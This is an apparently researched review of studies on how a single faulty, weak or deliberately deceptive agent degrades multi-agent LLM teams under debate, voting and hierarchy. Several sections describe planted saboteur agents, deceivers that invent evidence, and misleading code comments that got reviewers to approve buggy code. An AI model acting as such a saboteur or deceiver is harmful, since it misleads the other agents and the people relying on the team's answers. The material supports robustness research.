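The three structures scored almost equally without a fault, but with one faulty member, the linear teams' scores fell more than four times as much as the hierarchical teams' scores. When the coder was rewritten to make errors, linear teams scored lower with GPT-4o (30.1) than with the weaker GPT-3.5 (38.2), because GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make errors.

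Huang and colleagues put the hierarchical loss at 5.5% in the abstract, but at 12.1% and 9.2% in the conclusion. The abstract's figure is a drop in points, averaged over both models and both kinds of fault. The conclusion's figures match the relative losses for GPT-3.5 alone, whose score fell from 53.00 to 46.57 with a rewritten profile and to 48.12 with altered messages. Anyone comparing this study with another should check which of the three figures is being used.

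The kind of task mattered about as much as the structure:

| Task | Average drop in points | Drop relative to the fault-free score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 22.6 | 31% |
| Arithmetic | 9.9 | 23% |
| Text evaluation | 5.4 | 11% |
| Translation | 4.7 | 7% |

One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, while a translation with one clumsy sentence still earns most of its marks. A faulty member lowered programming scores by more than twice as many points as arithmetic scores. The relative losses were much closer, because the teams answered fewer than half of the arithmetic questions correctly even without a faulty member.

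On average, a team with a faulty member did worse than one healthy agent working alone. With GPT-3.5, the faulty teams scored 43.4 and 43.7, against 48.0 for the single agent. With GPT-4o, they scored 50.3 and 57.2, against 60.5. Much of the gap comes from programming, where GPT-4o teams with altered messages scored 60.2 against the single agent's 78.8. These teams slightly beat the single agent on the other three tasks. Healthy members did limit the damage, since a single GPT-3.5 agent with a rewritten profile solved only 3.9% of the programming problems, while teams that contained such an agent solved 44.9%.

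### Why the hierarchical teams lost least

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams and attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. That explanation combines two factors, having an agent in charge and having more than one agent attempt the same work. In MAD, the non-faulty debater answers the same question as the faulty one, so the judge has a good answer to choose. In Self-collaboration, only the coder writes the function, and the tester can only send it back. The experiment can't separate the effects of authority and duplication because the two changed together.

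Each structure has two systems, so one unusual system can also decide the outcome. The programming scores for GPT-3.5 with altered messages show how much the systems within a structure differed. "Subtle" errors are lines that run but do the wrong thing, and "syntax" errors break the rules of the programming language.

| System | Structure | No fault | Subtle errors | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
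| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchical system, and MetaGPT, a linear one, each lost 23.2 points to subtle errors. Most of the hierarchical systems' advantage on programming comes from MAD, which lost only 8.5 points.

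The averages also mix tasks in different proportions. Since Self-collaboration and SPP only wrote code, programming makes up two of the five results behind each linear and flat average, but two of the eight behind each hierarchical one. A faulty member hurt programming most, so its larger share makes the linear and flat teams look worse. For GPT-3.5 with altered messages, the published scores are detailed enough to correct the imbalance. If each task counts equally, the linear drop shrinks from 17.4 points to 14.4 and the flat drop from 14.1 to 9.7, while the hierarchical drop stays at 4.9. Linear teams still lose the most and hierarchical teams the least. But outside programming, the flat and hierarchical systems barely differed, losing only 2.4 and 1.2 points.

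A smaller test in the appendix is a fairer comparison, because both teams had four agents and answered the same arithmetic questions with GPT-3.5. In one team a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other all four agents exchanged answers with each other. The score of the team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% with a rewritten profile and to 28% with altered messages. The fully connected team's score fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, respectively. Its larger drops agree with the propagation condition in *From Spark to Fire*, under which a claim keeps circulating more easily in a complete graph than in a star. However, the two teams' drops differ by only one question out of 50 with a rewritten profile and two with altered messages.

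Hierarchical teams also lost the least with other models, but the order of flat and linear teams varied. With Llama-3.1-70B and rewritten profiles, hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9. With altered messages, the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1 points respectively, so linear teams lost less than flat ones.

The strongest reason to doubt that hierarchy itself protects a team comes from Zhou and colleagues, who planted message faults in teams of newer DeepSeek and Qwen models. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the disrupted runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. The hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, so no other agent did the worker's job and the worker's evidence had only one route. The flat team had an extra branch to the final decision, which raised the success rate by about 66 points over either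 of the other designs when the last handover of evidence failed. When the fault struck earlier, before the worker had produced any evidence to send along that branch, the designs differed by less than a point.

These were faults in messages. A faulty worker would have sent the same bad evidence down both routes, so the extra branch would not have protected a team from a faulty coder. In both studies, teams recovered if the sound information was still available somewhere. Zhou and colleagues also saw teams recover this way later in a run. In 110 runs of administrative tasks on a website, the sequential and hierarchical teams lost a message that reported what a page contained. The worker later read the data again in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

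### Which errors do the most damage

An unreliable agent might make a few mistakes in most of its messages or many mistakes in a few. Huang and colleagues varied the two separately on the programming task with GPT-3.5, where the six systems averaged 64.7 without a fault. With errors in a fifth of the lines of a fifth of the messages, the average was 60.6. They then raised either the share of faulty messages or the share of bad lines within each one:

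| Raised share | More messages faulty | More lines faulty per message |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| 60% | 47.5 | 53.8 |

At 60%, about 12% of all lines are bad in both columns, but they do more damage when they are spread over many messages. A message full of errors looks wrong, so the other agents ask for a new version, which is probably clean. In three of the systems, the score rose when the share of bad lines in each faulty message went from 40% to 60%. This protection depends on there being clean messages in between. When every message was faulty, the average score fell from 39.2 to 29.9 and then 22.8 as the share of bad lines rose from 20% to 40% and 60%.

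The finding is less general than the paper's summary suggests, since the two kinds of increase were equally harmful at 40% and differed in harm only at 60%. Self-collaboration also showed the opposite result, scoring 51.2 with frequent errors and 41.5 with dense ones.

Subtle errors did more damage than syntax errors for a similar reason. A missing bracket looks unlike the code a model learned from, but a loop that wrongly starts at 1 instead of 0 looks normal unless the reader knows what the program is for. Across the six systems, the average score was 39.2 with subtle errors and 47.8 with syntax errors. About two thirds of that gap comes from Self-collaboration, which runs the code through a compiler and so lost almost nothing to bad syntax. Without that system the gap is 3.4 points, and SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntax errors than with subtle ones.

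A reassuring code comment could hide an error that the agents would otherwise have found. In one case, a reviewing agent pointed out a bug in a function but approved the code when a comment on the faulty line claimed that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems, and that the agents with rewritten profiles made use of this.

The most harmful type of error also depends on what the task needs. In the flat teams that Zhou and colleagues tested, corrupted content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Incomplete content caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repair runs to fail. Part of this difference is due to the study's strict definition of success.

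### Faulty managers and faulty workers

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues corrupted only agents that did the work themselves. In a further test, they rewrote the profiles of agents that hand out the work, and programming scores were lower than with a faulty worker. Camel scored 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the assistant was. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. A reviewer can compare bad code with the specification, but a worker has little to check a bad instruction against, because the instruction is its only account of what the user wants and the worker's job is to carry it out.

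The differences are small, about seven or eight problems out of 164. The paper presents all the scores in the comparison as coming from rewritten profiles, but the two for faulty workers are the same as those from the runs with altered messages. The comparison may therefore be between two methods as well as two roles.

A test with two faulty agents is consistent with this. On the 50 arithmetic questions, AgentVerse scored 28% without a fault and 20% when the solver's messages contained errors. Adding a faulty critic lowered the score to 14%, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 12%, a difference of one question. The difference between adding a critic and adding a planner was much larger when the faults came from rewritten profiles. The score was then 16% with a faulty solver, 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% with a faulty solver and planner.

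### When a planted error improved the result

Some teams did better with a faulty member than without one. This happened in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model when Huang and colleagues altered messages, and in one of the 36 when they rewrote profiles. Five of the ten used MAD, whose largest gain was 12.1%, on text evaluation with GPT-3.5.

There are two proposed explanations for how a planted error can improve a team's result. The first is that correcting it can also fix an existing error. In one Camel run, the assistant had written a Fibonacci function that contained a mistake, and the injector added another just below it. The "user" agent noticed only the planted mistake and asked for a correction, but the assistant rewrote that part of the function and fixed both. The second explanation applies to debates, where copies of one model tend to agree and repeat themselves,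 and a strange answer can make them reconsider.

Some of the gains may be chance, since one item is worth 2 points on the arithmetic task and 1.25 on text evaluation. But the Fibonacci case shows a weakness in measuring damage this way. A planted error can trigger a review that the team should have done anyway, and the benefit of that review offsets some of the harm in the average. A subtle natural error would not attract the same attention.

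Longer discussions did not mean the team was recovering. With planted errors, Camel's failed programming runs averaged 11.6 rounds, compared with 8.9 for its successful ones. The agents kept working on the hard problems without solving them.

### When the fault is in the instructions

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and later experiments have used stronger ones, though still on benchmarks and not in deployed products. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted fifteen types of fault in three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote code for 164 problems, Camel shopped on a simulated website in 251 tasks, and Table-Critic answered 400 questions about tables. In Table-Critic a judge examines each answer and sends it back for correction if it finds a mistake. The robustness score is the share of the tasks a system could originally solve that it still solves with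 the fault:

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or misdirected messages | above 93% | not tested |
| A plan that cannot be carried out | 44–56% | above 89% |
| An agent with two conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent told to trust a colleague who makes errors | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

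Repeated messages did little harm in MetaGPT because its software filters out duplicates before any agent reads them. In most systems, agents also recovered from a badly formatted tool request, since the tool returned an error and the agent tried again. A false statement in an agent's reasoning produces no error to prompt a retry. With GPT-5, MetaGPT solved 99% of the problems, but after Jia and colleagues planted false statements, it solved only 45% of those it had solved before. With the older DeepSeek-V3, that figure was 23%.

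In the last row of the table, the better model did worse. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent without checking, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it, found the errors and started the correction. GPT-4o caused more damage than GPT-3.5 in the earlier experiment for much the same reason, since a model that is better at following instructions is also more likely to follow harmful ones.

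Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop of criticism and correction neutralises over 40% of the faults that ruin a linear workflow. Their results don't quite support this, because they tested each system on a different benchmark, and an error may be easier to notice in a table question than in a program. The low scores for vague instructions also need careful interpretation. If the injector changes "sort by revenue descending" to "organise the data appropriately", no team can be expected to recover the original request, however well its members check one another.

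### Errors that nobody planted

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents' naturally occurring errors. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and software repair. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with nine models from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every system had the same compute budget. Most combinations were tested on 50 to 100 tasks, but those on the two software and command-line benchmarks were tested on only 20.

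The study is best known for the statement that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Those figures sound like rates of failure. They are estimates, made from the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the records of each run, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues define a separate measure for failed tasks:

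task-level amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) ÷ (share of tasks a single agent fails)

The single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have an amplification of only 1.9. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. The average success rates imply values that are lower still for most designs:

| Design | Tasks solved | Ratio of failure rates | Amplification from tokens |
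|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent: no communication | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised: agents debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid: a coordinator and some debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised: a coordinator directs the rest | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The decentralised teams had the second-highest amplification but solved the most tasks. Consistent with this, in a regression that also included the model's ability, the number of tools and other properties of the team, the token measure's direct effect on performance was close to zero (p = 0.66, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant).

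High amplification was, however, significantly associated with lower scores on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), and the association remained significant when the researchers allowed for the similarity of results within a benchmark (p = 0.030). Kim, Gu and colleagues present it as their second main finding in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. But it is not among the three effects that survived a correction for testing nineteen at once. The token measure also has a single fixed value for each design, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the designs.

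The word "independent" can also mislead. In many studies, independent agents answer separately and then vote, but here a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. If three agents answer 4, 4 and 5, a vote returns 4, while joining the outputs returns all three numbers. The figure of 17.2 is therefore not evidence against majority voting.

Joining outputs works when each agent finds a different part of the answer. The independent teams scored 57% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but 70% lower on the Minecraft benchmark, where each step depends on the last. Teams with a coordinator also did badly on Minecraft, apparently because their messages used up computation that the agents needed for planning. In the records, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting it. A team with a coordinator assigned one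 agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which all the agents could see, and a third to do the crafting.

Coordination reduced some natural errors but introduced others. Single agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Misunderstandings between agents, which a single agent can't have, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

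These results don't isolate the effect of one bad member, because normally every agent in a team ran on the same model. The closest test mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web research benchmark. For all three companies, centralised teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than those with a strong coordinator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a team with a weak coordinator even beat a team made up only of the strong model, by 0.42 to 0.32. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, a faulty manager did more harm than a faulty worker. The results probably differ because the faulty managers had orders to get the task wrong, while a weak coordinator still passes on roughly the right task and capable workers can do the searching.

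The study's most robust result is that adding agents usually made things worse once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call this threshold a practical rule for choosing a design. Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, an article about an earlier version with 180 combinations, that the study's model picks the best design for 87% of unseen tasks. The later paper limits this claim to new combinations within benchmarks the model already covers. On software repair, single agents solved 52.2% of the tasks, and the four kinds of team solved between 44.4% and 51.1%. A faulty member would have further lowered the scores of teams that already did worse than a single agent.

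## Whether debate and voting dampen or amplify the fault

The simplest protection against one faulty agent is to give several agents the same task, have them work separately, and take the most common answer. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and then usually vote. When agents only vote, a faulty one controls just its own vote, but in a debate it can also influence how the others vote, and they can influence how it votes.

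### What a majority vote can absorb

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. If one of the three is always wrong, the majority is right only when the other two are both right. The probability of that is 0.8², or 64%, which is lower than the 80% accuracy of one healthy agent.

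| Agents | All healthy | One always wrong | Two always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 73.7% |

A team with one such fault therefore needs five members to do slightly better than a single healthy agent.

The table makes a strong assumption, though, that the faulty agent is always wrong. An agent can't miss every yes-or-no question unless it knows the answers, so the table describes a competent saboteur better than a weak model. An agent that guesses at random does less harm. In a team of three, the two healthy agents are both right on 64% of questions and disagree on 32%. The faulty agent's vote decides the result only when they disagree, and it is right half the time, so the group scores 64% + 16% = 80%.

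Voting can tolerate more wrong answers when a question has many possible answers, because honest mistakes tend to differ from one another. If five agents answer 12, 12, 15, 17 and 20, the correct answer of 12 wins with only two votes. This advantage shrinks when most mistaken agents choose the same tempting answer, and a saboteur who can predict that answer can add a vote to it.

### When the agents share their mistakes

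Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and so, to a lesser extent, do models with similar training. Let ρ be the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. A group of n agents then has the error-correcting weight of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent voters, five are worth 1.7, and no number of agents is ever worth more than 2.

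Suppose the healthy agents all succeed or fail together on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, with 80% accuracy on both. Five healthy agents then score 87.1%, compared with 94.2% if all their errors were independent. Seven agents with one saboteur score 85.1% instead of 90.1%, so adding voters to outvote the saboteur helps much less. The smallest team, three agents with one saboteur, improves from 64% to 72%, because the vote needs both healthy agents to be right, which happens more often if they succeed together.

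In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that small language models acting as judges shared almost all their errors. The models judged whether a student model's answer was correct, given a reference answer, in 64,824 judgements for each set-up. The best jury of three combined Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which were right 89.55%, 89.51% and 88.75% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 96.8% of the time. It was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone.

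### Why discussion may leave beliefs where they were

Debate could in principle reduce errors, because one agent can show another its mistake. However, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the benefit attributed to debate comes from the final vote. They support this with experiments and a mathematical model of how agents revise their beliefs.

In the model, each agent assigns a positive weight to every possible answer. To answer a question, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities around given weights, and then draws one answer using those probabilities. The two steps together produce each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. After each round, the agent counts the answers it has seen, including its own, and adds the counts to its weights:

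new weights = old weights + counts

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 5, with 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.8. Five identical agents answer, and on average four of them are right. The weights become 8 and 2, and the belief is still 0.8. In general, if the total weight is S, the belief is p and there are N agents, the expected belief after the round is

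(pS + pN) / (S + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Agents' beliefs during a debate behave this way. Discussion doesn't improve them on average, because hearing a wrong answer strengthens belief in it just as hearing a right one does. A particular debate can still drift towards the truth or away from it, depending on which answers come up first.

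The proof covers identical agents that all read one another. The result can fail in other arrangements, such as a ring of four agents, where an agent's neighbours may hold different beliefs from its own. Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly find the right answer if that is the answer each agent is most likely to give, even if each gives it less than half the time. By the same reasoning, if a shared misconception makes a wrong answer the most likely one, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it.

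Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when the average belief stays constant. By this reference's calculation from the update rule, five agents that start with weights of 4 and 1 are right 94.2% of the time if they vote at once and 92.0% of the time after one round of debate. After debating, the agents have all read the same five answers, so they lean the same way and their errors are correlated.

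### What Choi and colleagues measured

Choi and colleagues tested teams of five agents on seven benchmarks, which included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the average accuracies when every agent read all the others:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.769 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
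| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.724 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.676 |

The Qwen figures depend heavily on one arithmetic benchmark. On its 100 questions, the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, the vote scored 0.732, two rounds scored 0.734 and five rounds scored 0.711. Outside arithmetic, then, a short debate was about as good as a vote, and a long one was worse. With Llama, voting led two rounds of debate by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate differed little on four benchmarks, and the vote before debate was at least as good on three of them.

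Debate's earlier reputation may come partly from how researchers extracted the answers. On school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting under an older extraction method, which marked correct answers wrong when it couldn't find them in the text. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, Qwen scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with voting.

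The theory also predicts that the average accuracy of individual agents, before any vote, should stay level. On medical questions, Qwen's stayed at about 80% for five rounds. On formal logic it fell every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, and on school mathematics it fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. Random drift in individual debates should mostly cancel out over 126 logic questions, so a nine-point loss suggests that wrong answers were, on balance, more persuasive than right ones. The theory doesn't predict this because it assumes every answer has equal influence.

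The first exchange may have done even more damage. The published series begin at round 1, and the paper's notation uses round 0 for the answers before any debate. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, but the debating agents averaged 54.0% in round 1. If the series follow the paper's notation, the curves that look flattest omit the largest drop. Some of that drop could again be due to format, if debating agents more often failed to state a final answer as instructed.

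A more direct test fits the theory better. Choi and colleagues replayed the next round of a debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point, using a sparser network, and average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 points. The martingale is therefore a useful baseline, though real debates depart from it in both directions.

### The same model with one faulty agent

Choi and colleagues assumed that all the agents were honest. The rest of this calculation is this reference's own extension of their model. It has five agents, one of which gives the same wrong answer in every round. Each honest agent begins with a total weight of 5 and a belief of 0.8 in the right answer. In the first round, an average of 3.2 of the five answers are right, so the expected weight on the right answer becomes 7.2 out of 10.

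| Round | Total weight | Expected weight on the right answer | Honest agents' mean belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 15 | 10.08 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20 | 12.77 | 0.64 |

If the total weight before a round is S, the round multiplies the mean belief by (S + 4)/(S + 5). This factor is always below 1, so the mean belief falls every round, but by less each time. After ten rounds it is about 0.53. The faulty agent can cause this decline through repetition alone, without being especially persuasive.

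The effect on the vote is larger. If the agents vote before any discussion, one saboteur lowers the group's accuracy from 94.2% to 81.9%, a loss of 12.3 points. If they vote after one round of debate, the saboteur lowers it from 92.0% to 68.4%, a loss of 23.6 points. Debate nearly doubles the damage in this model because the saboteur keeps its own vote and also shifts the other four agents' votes.

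The size of the effect depends on how firmly the honest agents hold their views. If they start with a total weight of 50 instead of 5, their mean belief falls only from 0.80 to 0.76 over three rounds. The model also leaves out the examination of reasons that debate is supposed to provide, because its agents only count answers. A real agent might reject a saboteur's bad argument, or might find a good-sounding one more convincing than an answer given without reasons.

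### How agents respond to weaker colleagues

Weak models are a natural test of how debate handles a faulty agent, because they argue for wrong answers without being instructed to. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three made up from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five repetitions, and voted before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, including all ten on common-sense questions but only four of the ten on school mathematics. Many of the changes were smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which was about two points.

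Four teams show what a weak member cost on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Team | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |

Replacing one Llama agent with Mistral lowered the team's score by 9.8 points before debate and 14.2 points after it, so debate amplified the harm. In the GPT team, the same replacement had no measurable effect before debate and lowered the score by 1.4 points after it, which is within the noise. Stronger agents seem to be less affected by a weak one, at least when they outnumber it.

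Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents to maximise a payoff they would receive for correct answers. Such an instruction doesn't help an agent that can't tell which of two arguments is sound. The agents didn't hold on to right answers more often, and in many cases they gave up more of them.

More recent small models also did worse when they debated a simple verdict. In Laddha and colleagues' study, three judges exchanged critiques for up to five rounds, then took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. The best group of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to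 discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can displace a right one without adding any information. The judges could also see the reference answer, so they needed little advice.

### More agreement, including on wrong answers

A debate takes more computation than a single vote, and extra thinking could change answers even if the agents never talked. To separate the effect of talking from that of extra thinking, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a model either debate for three rounds or reconsider their own answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's, which they call reflection. They drew the questions from a new set of 2,400 on knowledge, values and safety, and compared accuracy only on questions with a reference answer, a fixed set of options and readable answers from every agent.

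| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

A group can become more accurate overall while also agreeing unanimously on wrong answers more often. If two of three agents agree on a wrong answer, the majority vote is wrong whether or not the third agent switches to it. If it does switch, the group's score stays the same, but the final answers no longer show any disagreement, so anyone relying on that disagreement as a warning sign would miss the error.

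Of the groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, 73% to 83% agreed on the answer that already had two votes. This should help when only the faulty agent is wrong. But in the team of three where one agent is always wrong and the others are each right 80% of the time, exactly one of the other agents errs on 32% of questions, forming a wrong majority with the faulty agent. If the pattern Batra and colleagues observed holds for such a team, debate will often make that wrong answer unanimous.

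Longer debates left the agents with almost no independence. Batra and colleagues ran debating and reflecting groups for twelve rounds on 600 questions, then applied the formula for effective voters to the questions on which the agents had first disagreed. Three debating agents ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, a correlation above 0.9, while three reflecting agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Of the groups that started in disagreement, 94% to 99% of the debating ones ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting ones.

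Many agents appeared to have switched answers before they wrote any reasoning. Batra and colleagues forced Qwen agents to answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer during reflection. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 52.4% and 35.4%. A well-argued revision in a debate transcript is therefore weak evidence that the argument caused the change.

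Descriptions of an agent's colleagues also change how much they influence it. The researchers described the sender of a message as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. They then measured the ratio of the probability the reader gave the sender's answer to the probability it gave its own earlier answer. A strong record instead of a poor one multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. The title of professor multiplied it by about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. Showing agents one another's past performance may therefore help them discount a member that has always been weak, but it would give more influence to a member that earned a good record and then became faulty.

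All three models have ten billion parameters or fewer, so the figures may not carry over to larger models. The figures do agree with those of Becker and colleagues, who studied honest agents misled by a false passage and found that debate was never significantly better than a vote when the group had one such agent.

### When one member sets out to deceive

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of deliberate persuasion, separated the effect of an adversary's own wrong vote from its influence on the other agents. Three agents debated for three rounds while one of them argued for a wrong answer it had received in advance. The agents answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with five repetitions. The study compared the majority's accuracy in the first and last rounds. Because the adversary had already cast its wrong vote in the first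 round, any later fall in accuracy reflects what happened during the discussion.

In these 2024 tests, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points between the first and last rounds with GPT-3.5, and by 12 to 25 with Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, could resist the simple persuader. Its change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and the honest agents ended further from the adversary's answer than they began.

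A more persuasive adversary removed some of that protection. Amayuelas and colleagues had the adversary write several arguments and send the one that a second model rated most convincing. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, GPT-4o teams gained 2.6 points in the original debates but lost 5 against this adversary. These models are long out of date, so the experiment is more useful for its design than as a guide to how current models behave.

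Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a mixture of agents, a design with no vote. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a seventh, the aggregator, reads the second set and writes the final answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, a GPT-4-based judge preferred the mixture's answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time. With one deceptive agent among the seven, that fell to 37.9%, which wiped out the benefit of using a mixture.

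The damage was far worse on questions about long passages that the aggregator couldn't read. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator and each agent holding only part of the passage, the mixture without a deceiver was right 92.8% of the time. One deceiver in the second layer cut this to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that Mixtral scored alone without the passage. The deceiver could invent evidence, and it argued against the right answer as well as for a wrong one.

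That was the most severe case Wolf and colleagues found, and the design gave the deceiver unusual power. The honest agents had the right answer but could send only arguments for it, and the aggregator had no text to check those arguments against. A vote in the second layer would have counted two right answers against one wrong one. The damage was smaller with larger aggregators, though models of 70 and 405 billion parameters differed little.

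Three deceivers did more harm in the first layer than in the second, even though the second is closer to the final answer. In the second layer they read honest answers before writing their own, which weakened their deception. When Wolf and colleagues told them to ignore those answers, they did more harm in the second layer. True messages can therefore restrain a deceiver, much as false ones mislead an honest agent, but only if the deceiver takes them into account. The researchers also propose defences, partly inspired by the elaborate elections of medieval Venice, and report that these recover most of the lost performance.

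### When debate is worth having

The case for debate is strongest on problems where agents can check each other's reasoning as well as their answers. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about one another. The agents discussed one character at a time, so an agent could point to the exact statement that contradicted another agent's solution.

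| Characters in the puzzle | Group fully correct before debate | Group fully correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

These gains are much larger than any loss in the multiple-choice experiments. Voting can't explain them, because the scores before debate already come from a majority vote. Part of the improvement could come from working through the puzzle step by step during the debate. The agents would probably have improved if they had done this alone, but the comparison has no equivalent of Batra's reflection condition to test that. Tie-breaking by a supervising model such as GPT-5 could also explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because the agents' individual scores, which don't depend on the tie-breaker, rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on the smallest puzzles.

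Teams of stronger models finished with higher accuracy, and strong agents were better at switching from a wrong majority answer to the right one. When they began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0% of the time. In one team, the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Agents that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it had the strongest association with a correct final solution.

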